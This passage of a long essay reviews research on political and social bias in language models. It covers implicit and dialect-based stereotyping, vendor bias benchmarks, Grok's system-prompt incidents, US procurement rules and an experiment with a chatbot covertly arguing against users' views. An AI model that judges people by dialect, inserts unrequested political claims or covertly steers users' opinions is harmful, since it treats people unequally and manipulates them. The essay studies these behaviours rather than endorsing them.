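Given Jang and colleagues' results, post-training is a likelier cause of the flattening than the pretraining loss, and all four models had been through some of it. Wang and colleagues attribute the flattening to the pretraining loss, which they argue rewards the most likely text. But that loss is lowest when a model copies the proportions in its corpus, so it does not by itself explain why less common views disappear. A shortage of text by a group's own members could make the flattening worse.

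Newer models still understate differences between people. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data*, tested 15 models against seven surveys and found that the models reduced real variety to simplified types when prompts gave little information about each person. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested 37 models using profiles of real Lithuanian employees. The best model scored 0.81 for similarity to real survey data, compared with 0.82 for a statistical method that used no language model and 0.89 for the same employees' real answers. A simple classifier could almost always distinguish a model's answers from people's.

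Accurate averages can hide these problems. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026), a review of this research, describes one test in which simulated answers differed from the real shares by an average of about 12 percentage points across nearly 300 questions. In another, the averages were fairly close, but 48% of the estimated relationships between variables differed significantly from those in the human data. A political party that tested a policy on simulated voters could therefore estimate overall support fairly well but be wrong about which voters oppose it.

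## Can a model that states no opinion still be biased?

A model that states no opinion can still favor one side through the words it uses, the people it recommends or the requests it refuses. When a model takes no stance, researchers have nothing to compare with a party's or a country's positions. Training an assistant to avoid prejudiced statements may do little to change the associations it learned from its corpus.

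### Associations in word vectors

Researchers measured such associations before chat assistants existed. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan studied GloVe in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2016, published in *Science* in 2017). GloVe is a program that represents each word as a vector, a list of 300 numbers. Its developers had trained it on about 840 billion words of web text. The more often two words occur near each other in that text, the more similar their vectors tend to be.

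The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures this similarity. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. To see whether a word w is closer to one set of words, A, than to another, B, the researchers calculated

s(w, A, B) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

In the following example, with invented cosines, A is a set of men's names and B a set of women's names.

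| Word | Average cosine with men's names | Average cosine with women's names | Association score |
|---|---|---|---|
| salary | 0.28 | 0.18 | +0.10 |
| office | 0.25 | 0.19 | +0.06 |
| wedding | 0.14 | 0.26 | −0.12 |
| parents | 0.20 | 0.24 | −0.04 |

The career words average 0.08 and the family words −0.08, a difference of 0.16. Dividing this by the standard deviation of the four scores, 0.086, gives an effect size of 1.86. The effect size, which can't exceed 2, measures how cleanly the two sets of words separate. If all four scores were ten times smaller, the effect size would still be 1.86.

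The effect size for career and family words was 1.81. European American names were also closer to pleasant words than African American names were. Some associations matched facts about the world. Across 50 occupations, the strength of a job title's association with women correlated at 0.90 with women's share of that job's American workforce.

GloVe cannot answer questions or state opinions, but software that uses it can treat people unequally. Caliskan and colleagues describe a simple program that rates movie reviews by adding up how pleasant their words are. It would give a sentence a higher score if the character in it had a European American name.

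### Why later training can leave associations in place

Post-training raises the probability of good answers to a sample of requests. If the sample includes a refusal to agree that women are bad managers, the model learns to reject that claim and others like it. But the sample may not include a request to choose which member of a couple should lead a management workshop, so the model's answer to such a request may hardly change. Jessica (2024), in *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, argues that fine-tuning changes a model's answers to inputs like those it covers, with no guarantee about its answers to other inputs.

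Developers would not want to delete every association. Jessica suggests that a model should probably keep associating yoga more with women, since more women do it, and should know that men have historically worked outside the home more often. This knowledge helps a model describe stereotypes but also makes it possible for the model to apply them.

Post-training does not always remove even fairly visible favoritism. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models favored the writer's own group and disparaged outsiders, and so did some models trained with instruction tuning or preference optimization.

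### Pairing words and assigning people

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, first gave GPT-4 standard tests of open prejudice, and it did well. When a question lacked the information needed to choose between two people, GPT-4 correctly said so 98% of the time.

The researchers then tested eight assistants, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2, for 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. They call these biases "implicit" because the tests measure them indirectly, and they make no claim about an unconscious mind. In the word-association task, a model writes one of two words next to each item in a list. Given 14 school subjects, GPT-4 wrote "girl" next to five of the seven humanities and "boy" next to five of the seven sciences. The bias score adds these two shares and subtracts 1:

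5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43

A score of 1 means every pairing fits the stereotype, and 0 means no overall bias in either direction. GPT-4 scored 1 in one test of race, pairing "white" with all eight pleasant words and "black" with all eight unpleasant ones. That result is hard to interpret, because "black" also has gloomy meanings unrelated to race. When the test used African names instead of the word "black", the models showed less bias.

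In the decision task, a model writes short profiles of two people and then assigns each a role. For example, after describing a married couple, Julia and Ben, GPT-4 tended to suggest that Julia lead a workshop on weddings and that Ben lead one on management. It was also more likely to recommend a Black candidate for a secretary's job and a White candidate for an executive's.

Both tasks showed statistically significant bias for 19 of the 21 stereotypes, but with tens of thousands of prompts, even a small bias is statistically significant. The reported statistics imply that the average bias was about 0.42 standard deviations in the word task and 0.22 in the decision task. Since each decision was a choice between two assignments, 0.22 means that about 61% of decisions went against the disadvantaged group, compared with 50% for an unbiased model.

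Bai and colleagues gave GPT-4 both tasks in a single prompt to see whether its word associations predicted its decisions. An increase of 1 in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68. If a score of 0 meant a 50% chance of such a decision, a score of 1 would mean a 73% chance. This result probably overstates how well the word task predicts behavior elsewhere. The decisions used the same stereotypes as the word lists, and GPT-4's pairings were already in the conversation when it decided, so it may simply have stayed consistent with them.

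Asking about one person at a time, instead of comparing two, reduced the bias. GPT-4 answered yes to women studying science 91% of the time and to women studying the humanities 100%. But it approved unfavorable assignments for members of disadvantaged groups 85% of the time, compared with 59% for other people.

### Judgments about a dialect

Dialect is a less obvious cue that a question concerns prejudice than a name or the word "woman". *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) used 2,019 tweets in African American Language and a translation of each into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up", which becomes "I am so happy when I wake up" in translation. The researchers put each version into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and compared the probabilities of adjectives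 like "intelligent" and "lazy". Because people who speak different dialects often write about different things, they also tested unpaired tweets and got similar results.

The twelve models, which range from GPT-2 to a 2023 version of GPT-4, are old by current standards. All of them associated African American Language with less prestigious jobs, though GPT-3.5 did so less clearly. Cook, soldier and guard were among the jobs most associated with it, and psychologist, professor and economist were among the least. In imaginary trials where the defendant's tweet was the only evidence, the models chose conviction in 68.7% of cases when the tweet was in African American Language and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For a defendant guilty of murder, they chose death over life in prison in 27.7% and 22.8% of cases, respectively. Courts don't decide cases this way, so the percentages are weak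 evidence about real trials, but only the defendant's language could account for the differences.

The researchers also asked the models directly about African Americans. The table shows the average favorability, from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), of the adjectives that two OpenAI models associated most strongly with African Americans or with the dialect.

| What the prompt contained | GPT-3, without human feedback | GPT-3.5, with human feedback |
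|---|---|---|
| The words "African American" or similar | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Only text in the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The openly stated stereotypes became much more positive, but the small change for the dialect was not statistically significant. GPT-3.5 may have differed from GPT-3 in other ways, so human feedback may not explain all of the improvement. Hofmann and colleagues point out that common feedback datasets have no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally.

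A general dislike of nonstandard English doesn't seem to explain the result either. The researchers also tested Appalachian English and text containing random errors, and neither nonstandard dialect in general nor errors accounted for the stereotypes. Post-training could add to the problem. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes earlier research showing that reward models often score African American Language lower.

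### Newer models and models that reason first

Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word-association task on newer models, with and without written reasoning before the answer. Of the original study's 21 stereotypes, they used 15 that had shown consistent bias, so the average scores would probably be lower across all 21.

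| Model | Bias score without reasoning | Bias score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1 without, o3 with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The Claude result is the clearest evidence that reasoning can lower the score, because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model. The OpenAI comparison involves two models, and Llama reasoned only because the researchers prompted it to.

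Reasoning did not weaken every kind of association. Words such as "cause" and "restore" are neutral, but people tend to use the first about bad things and the second about good ones. The models reproduced these associations with or without reasoning. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning may bring in values that developers emphasized in training, which include avoiding racism but not avoiding negative associations with a word like "cause". They also warn that a reasoning model may do better on this test without being less biased in use.

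A follow-up question can have a similar effect. *Could you be wrong* (2025) tests prompts that make a model reconsider its answer. After one such prompt, ChatGPT pointed out the bias in its own word pairings. It had the information needed to notice the stereotype but had not used it in its first answer.

The dialect bias persists in newer models. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) had 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, answer yes-or-no questions about 35 short texts, each written in both dialects. When a text was in African American Language, the models on average described the writer as hireable 30.5 percentage points less often and as intelligent 17.9 points less often, and they called the text professional in tone 77.4 points less often.

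The last gap is the largest but the weakest evidence of prejudice, since it could reflect employers' expectation of standard English in formal writing, which doesn't explain the gap in judgments of intelligence. The texts may exaggerate all the gaps, because Törnberg wrote the dialect versions from a list of grammatical features, and Hofmann and colleagues had found that models responded with stronger stereotypes to texts with more of these features. The study also did not compare answers with and without reasoning, so it doesn't show whether reasoning reduces the dialect penalty as it reduced some word-association scores.

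A model can show more bias when it compares people directly. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, 2026) had three models rate the paired tweets for 12 traits, such as politeness and laziness. The gap between the two versions' ratings was larger when a model saw both tweets together than when it rated each alone, which agrees with Bai and colleagues' finding about decisions.

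Naming the dialect in the prompt widened the gap further, whereas Hofmann and colleagues found that open mentions of race produced positive stereotypes. The results may differ because Hofmann and colleagues' prompts asked about African Americans as people, while the later ones labeled a tweet as African American Vernacular English. A model could have learned to praise the group and still rate its dialect as unsophisticated.

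### Whether the tests resemble real use

Jessica notes that with so many possible prompts, a determined researcher can always find some that produce bias, and suggests giving more weight to tasks that people are likely to use a model for. By that standard, the word-association task is weak evidence of harm, because few people ask a chatbot to write "boy" or "girl" next to a list of school subjects. Bai and colleagues present the association task as a first indicator of a problem, and acknowledge that their decision task may be unrealistic because it mirrors the word lists.

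Two hiring tests found bias in opposite directions. In Bai and colleagues' test, GPT-4 tended to steer people with Black, Asian, Hispanic and Arabic names toward lower-status jobs. In Törnberg's test, all 19 models rated people with Black names as more hireable than people with White names, by 3.1 points on average, and people with Arab names by 7.6 points. The tests used different models and different tasks. The first asked the model to divide two jobs between two people, and the second asked whether a person was hireable. A biased association is therefore a reason to test the task a company plans to automate, but it does not predict even the direction of the result.

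The objection has less force against the dialect studies. Researchers and companies already use models to label text, and an employer that ranks applicants compares them with one another. Small gaps can matter when a model processes many texts. In Törnberg's study, texts with Black names were 1.2 percentage points more likely to receive the label "aggressive", which would mean 12,000 extra labels in a million such texts.

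Törnberg suggests that developers may have overcorrected for names because auditors can easily check them. An audit that changed only the applicant's name would miss a penalty of about 30 points for dialect.

### Bias in answers that look balanced

*Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025), a survey of this research, says that bias can also appear in word choice, style and theme. An answer to a value-laden question can give both sides and still favor one through such choices. It has to present one side's arguments first and choose terms for whatever is disputed. For example, an answer about abortion may refer to a "fetus" or an "unborn child", and one about migration to "undocumented" or "illegal" immigrants. A base model would usually use whichever term is more common in similar text, and so convey any attitude that readers hear in it.

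*Clash of Languages* and Buyl and colleagues' study of political figures measured slant in text that states no opinion, and *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* measured what answers leave out. None shows how much the order of arguments or the choice of words contributes to bias.

A researcher could test for bias in the order of arguments by asking a model 100 times for a balanced answer on whether to lift a ban and counting how often the case for lifting it came first. If each side were equally likely to come first, the count would fall between 40 and 60 about 96% of the time. A count of 80 would show a preference, but perhaps only for stating the case for any proposal before the case against it. The researcher should therefore also ask whether to keep the ban. If the arguments for lifting it still usually came first, that convention could not explain the order.

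Refusals are easier to count, and the Oversight Board counted them for requests to criticize the authorities. The refusals stated no opinion about any government, but models helped less with criticizing restrictive governments than permissive ones.

Refusals can also hide a bias from an audit. The models Bai and colleagues tested refused about 20% of the decision tests, most often those about guilt and weapons, but none of the word-association tests. In Törnberg's experiment with names, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave usable answers to only about 70% of the questions because safety filters blocked some questions about negative traits. The analysis excluded the missing answers. If a model refuses the questions on which it would be most biased, the remaining answers will make its associations look weaker than they are.

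## What can be changed, and what should the answers reflect?

Developers can change a model's leaning by retraining it on balanced data, rewarding variety, or collecting deliberately varied candidate answers. A standing instruction can also shift the answers without any training. But developers and governments that buy models have to decide what the answers should reflect before any of these methods is useful.

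### What OpenAI and Anthropic score

OpenAI's test of political bias, published in October 2025, has about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of each question ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative wording. On immigration, the neutral version asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The charged conservative version says the country is being invaded and asks why it doesn't use the military.

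GPT-5 thinking, one of OpenAI's models, grades each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1. It checks for five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's stance, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully than another, and refusing without a valid reason. Among older models, scores reached 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and OpenAI reports that the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Strongly charged liberal prompts reduced objectivity the most. Even the reference answers OpenAI prepared to illustrate its standard scored above zero.

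The grader, GPT-5 thinking, was also one of the models tested. If it treats a slanted framing as plain description, it may use that framing in its answers and then fail to penalize it. OpenAI checked the grader against its own reference answers, so the check relies on the same idea of objectivity. Westwood and colleagues avoided this problem by asking Americans of both parties to judge the answers.

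OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes recipes and computer code, so the rate among political responses would be higher. If 5% of responses concerned politics, 0.01% of all responses would equal 0.2% of the political ones, which is still low. The estimate relies on the same grading method as the main test, which covers American English and leaves out answers that draw on web search.

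In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic tested six models with paired requests from opposing political sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether each model gave both sides equally helpful answers (even-handedness), whether it acknowledged opposing views, and whether it refused. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness and GPT-5 scored 89%. The table shows all three measures for the other four models.

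| Model | Even-handed pairs | Answers acknowledging opposing views | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

The comparison was not quite equal because the Claude models ran with a system prompt that Anthropic had recently updated to ask for even-handedness, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can appreciably affect the result. The best scores, including Claude Sonnet 5.5's later result, are so close to 100% that the test can barely distinguish the leading models.

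As graders, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of the pairs of answers, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. But two graders can agree because they make the same mistake, and they can also differ about what counts as fair. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two models disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer looked helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

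Most of the paired requests in Anthropic's test name a side to argue or analyze, so the score mainly reflects how well a model serves users who already have a position. A model could write equally good essays for and against a wealth tax, yet favor the tax whenever a user asks for an essay without naming a side. IssueBench's neutral requests would reveal that leaning. Anthropic's test also focuses on American politics, scores only one reply at a time, and weights every topic equally.

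Anthropic also trains for this behavior by rewarding answers that fit a list of written character traits, one of which is to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". Published principles, including the constitution it released for Claude in January 2026, let outsiders criticize the aim as well as the result, but the model may not follow them.

### Grok's changing instructions

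xAI has shown how quickly an instruction can change a model's answers. In May 2025, as Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recount in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the system prompt and started publishing Grok's prompts. In July 2025 it told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. The company removed that line within days, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages.

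A published prompt shows a model's instructions but not what it learned in training, and xAI has disclosed little about that. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, notes that xAI acknowledged political bias in the model card for Grok 4, a summary of its training and tests, but gave no meaningful detail about remedies. The card for Grok 4.1 did not contain the word "bias".

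Grok 4 scored 96% on Anthropic's test. A later version, Grok 4.3, took positions to the right of its competitors on several Swedish issues when the requests were neutral. The versions and countries differ, but the results are compatible because a model can write well for both sides and still favor one by default.

### Asking the public to write the principles

A company can ask the public for principles instead of writing them itself. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The participants produced 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept statements with support across different groups of voters, turned them into a constitution and trained a model on it. About half of the ideas in this public constitution overlapped with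 those in Anthropic's own constitution at the time. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's, but the two had similar political leanings.

That last result is unsurprising, because a rule that must appeal to every group can require honesty or respect but can't include a position on abortion that half the voters reject. The method gives general principles more legitimacy than a company's staff could, but it leaves the most divisive questions open. The participants were also all American, so their agreement shows little about what users elsewhere would accept.

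### The US rules on "woke AI"

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order that President Trump signed on July 23, 2025, applies to language models that federal agencies buy. These models must be truthful about facts, acknowledge uncertainty and be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in the answers unless a user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. Vendors can disclose such judgments by sharing documents such as the system prompt or test results. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor broke the rules and did not correct the problem, the vendor pays to remove the model.

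Because the ban includes the word "intentionally," it doesn't clearly cover implicit bias, which nobody intended. Such bias may still conflict with the order's demand for neutral tools. The order's examples mostly concern apparent design choices. One is an image generator that changed the race or sex of the Founding Fathers because, according to the order, its training put diversity ahead of accuracy.

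*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), explains how agencies should apply the order. Agencies must ask every vendor for a policy on acceptable use, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. They may also request the results of bias tests, but only if they decide they need more information, so an agency can buy a model without seeing any test results. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their procedures, and the guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

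By late 2026, the contract wording vendors faced depended on who was buying. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, proposed a contract clause that drew more than 75 comments. Many contractors run or resell other companies' models. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that a trade group objected that these contractors generally cannot guarantee neutrality.

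The final version of the GSA's AI contract clause took effect on October 19, 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that it mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and removes the ban on partisan judgments. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The government may still test a model for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend its use at any time. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, adds that formal rulemaking will follow, so the wording could change again.

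The Pentagon stayed closer to the original order. In an October 20 memo, it called compliance mandatory and supplied contract templates for enforcing the principles, as Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

The best argument for the order is that taxpayers should not fund models that sacrifice accuracy to a political agenda, and that the order restricts only what the government buys. Critics reply that the government's definition of neutrality is not neutral. The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, argues that companies would have to conform to the administration's ideology. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) observes that the order's account of bias leans toward the government's position on contentious issues such as diversity programs. The order lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts it objects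 to. A model that accurately summarizes research on either subject could meet the order's truth requirement and still seem to violate its neutrality requirement.

Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* says the order's largely undefined standard raises serious concerns about free speech. But a purchasing rule is easier to defend than a general ban. Even Techdirt's *President Trump's War On "Woke AI" Is A Civil Liberties Nightmare*, which calls the order censorship, accepts that the government may limit its purchases to services that reflect its views. The harder legal question is whether the government is using its contracts to control what companies offer everyone else.

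The order also has free-market critics. The R Street Institute's *Trump's Woke AI Efforts Should Focus on the Real Problem* calls neutrality a worthy goal but says it does not translate into policy that is easy to enforce.

Hickok objects that the guidance is too weak because vendors evaluate their own models and agencies need to revise existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". Hickok's organization and others told OMB that Grok violated the order, citing its claims about South Africa and responses that appeared to cast doubt on the Holocaust's death toll, but agencies continued to expand its use. Selective enforcement makes a neutrality rule partisan, however the rule is worded.

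### How far a slant moves users

Models can be very persuasive when they openly argue a case. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people in which AI systems persuaded participants more reliably than championship debaters and professional canvassers did. The advantage seemed to come from supplying a lot of information quickly. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that models also outperformed standard campaign advertisements, though some were more persuasive than others.

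In those experiments, people had a conversation meant to change their minds. Velez and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could change people's views by arguing during ordinary use. They built a chatbot, let people get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for another eight weeks. One group's chatbot secretly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fit naturally into a conversation. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and one of them ended the study with a single conversation that openly argued against each person's view.

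| Treatment | Change on the full attitude scale | Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |

The changes are in the direction the chatbot argued. The 1-point estimate has a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect on that question could be zero. The researchers calculated both percentage-point figures after the experiment to make the results easier to picture.

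Part of the explanation is that people seldom encountered the covert argument. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage such conversations, 40% of the covert group never encountered it. Rarity isn't the whole explanation, because people whose earlier conversations offered the most openings encountered the argument more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but their views did not change more. The covert group's passages about basic income were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group.

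A side experiment is closer to the case of a user asking a slanted assistant directly about a topic. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that either gave a balanced account or quietly presented a more positive view. The positive version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later. A slant can therefore noticeably affect people who raise the subject themselves, even if the chatbot does not openly try to persuade them.

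In one week of September 2026, only about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, policy or social issues, and users asked for a voting recommendation in about 0.01%. Participants in the covert group rated their chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it, so a company whose chatbot has an obvious slant could lose customers.

The researchers gave the chatbot a deliberate instruction on one issue that few people feel strongly about, and the experiment lasted only weeks, so the results don't measure the effect of an implicit bias across many subjects. An unplanned bias would reach users on many issues for years, but the chatbot might also argue for it less persistently. The study gives good reason to doubt that a subtle bias can rapidly change a country's politics, but little evidence about whether the effects of many small biases add up.

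### Whether neutrality is possible

Fisher and colleagues argue that complete political neutrality is impossible. Neutrality depends on values, such as tolerance and civility, that some people reject. Staying out of a dispute tends to favor the stronger side. Neutrality is also difficult to verify, because nobody can foresee all of an answer's consequences or be certain of the developer's intentions. A model that is balanced on average can still give one user a slanted answer by chance.

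The argument is a sound objection to the claim that a model can be neutral by every standard, but it does not show that all models are equally biased. On Anthropic's test, Llama 4 scored 66% and Gemini 97%, a large difference even if no score could establish perfect fairness. Fisher and colleagues accept that models can differ in this way, and borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality comes in degrees. They also discuss a more modest form of neutrality that may be possible, in which the reasons for a rule do not assume that one way of life is better than another.

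Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways to approximate neutrality, which can't all be used at once. For example, "uniform neutrality" means giving similar answers to everyone, while "reflective neutrality" means mirroring each user's own bias. Another proposal is a "political nutrition label" that would describe a model's leanings on economic and social questions, with separate labels for different countries. Readers could then correct for a known slant, although Fisher and colleagues note that biased models can influence even people who know about the bias. A market of many differently biased models would also approximate neutrality, but it would require more political variety than current assistants offer.

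### Six aims and two difficult questions

Developers have proposed or could adopt at least six aims for value-laden answers. Two questions show how these aims can lead to different answers. The first, asked in the United States in 1958, is whether it is wrong for a Black person and a white person to marry. Gallup found that year that 4% of Americans approved of such marriages. The second is whether to ban genetically modified food. In Pew Research Center surveys published in 2015, 88% of American scientists but only 37% of the public said such food was generally safe to eat.

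| Aim | Interracial marriage in 1958 | Genetically modified food |
|---|---|---|
| Match national opinion | Calls the marriage wrong | Repeats the public's doubts about safety |
| Match world opinion | Depends on opinion in other countries | May repeat similar doubts from more countries |
| Present all serious views | Includes the case against the marriage | Explains both sides but must weigh the safety evidence |
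| Decline to take sides | Gives the couple no support | May withhold a well-supported fact |
| Follow the evidence | Corrects false claims about harm | Reports that the food is safe but can't settle the ban |
| Adapt to the user | Agrees with whoever is asking | May give opponents and supporters different facts |

Answers could reflect national opinion, which has democratic legitimacy. If an assistant reflects the public's views, a company's staff and contractors have less power to impose their own, and pollsters can check the result. This approach would also help groups that models have represented poorly, such as older people and churchgoers. But a majority can be prejudiced or mistaken. A developer could make an exception for basic rights, but then the list of rights, rather than the polls, would determine the answers to the hardest questions.

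**World opinion** suits a product with users in many countries and would counter the Western bias of current models. Averaging across countries can reduce the influence of one nation's prejudice, but also of its progress, by pulling answers back toward views that most of its people have abandoned. A Dane who asks about Danish taxes also has little reason to want an answer based mostly on opinion in Asia.

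**Presenting all serious views** respects users' ability to decide for themselves and shows them arguments they may not have considered. But if the number of supporters decided which views were serious, an assistant in 1958 would have had to include the case against interracial marriage and might have left out the case for it. Balance can also weaken a principle that a developer wants to uphold. Fisher and colleagues considered direct answers appropriate for questions about rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but when they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it presented several perspectives on 68.8% of those questions.

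**Declining to take sides** limits the influence of a company whose assistant is used by millions of people. Users may welcome this, since Harrison reports that prompting models to be more neutral produced answers that more users trusted. An assistant can decline to give an opinion and still explain the issue, but refusing to discuss it at all may keep members of a minority from learning their rights.

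Following the evidence is the best aim for factual questions. An assistant that matched public opinion on genetically modified food would mislead most of its users about whether the food is safe. But toxicology cannot determine how much to value traditional farming or a consumer's right to avoid a product. Experts can also mistake their values for findings, as many scientists did when they supported eugenics in the early twentieth century. An assistant that defers to experts should therefore explain the evidence, not just report how many agree.

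**Adapting to the user** lets an assistant serve people who want different things from it. A religious user may want religious advice, and a campaigner may want help with one side of a case. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* describes settings for tone and style that don't change the facts. If an assistant also adapted its moral judgments, it would reassure the couple in 1958 but also confirm their neighbors' prejudice. Models already change their political answers after a single sentence about who is asking, so users might get adapted answers without requesting them.

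The aims conflict less when a developer applies them to different parts of a question. An assistant can report the evidence on food safety, then give the main arguments for and against a ban without taking a side. It can also help a user argue for either side on request. Anthropic's published guidance for Claude combines the aims in roughly this way. Under that guidance, Claude should be factually accurate on every topic and present several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus".

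That rule handles the food question well, because scientists largely agree about safety and people still disagree about the ban. It would have failed the couple in 1958, when Americans were close to a moral consensus against them. A developer that wants an assistant to defend such a couple has to commit to equal rights in advance, even where most users disagree.
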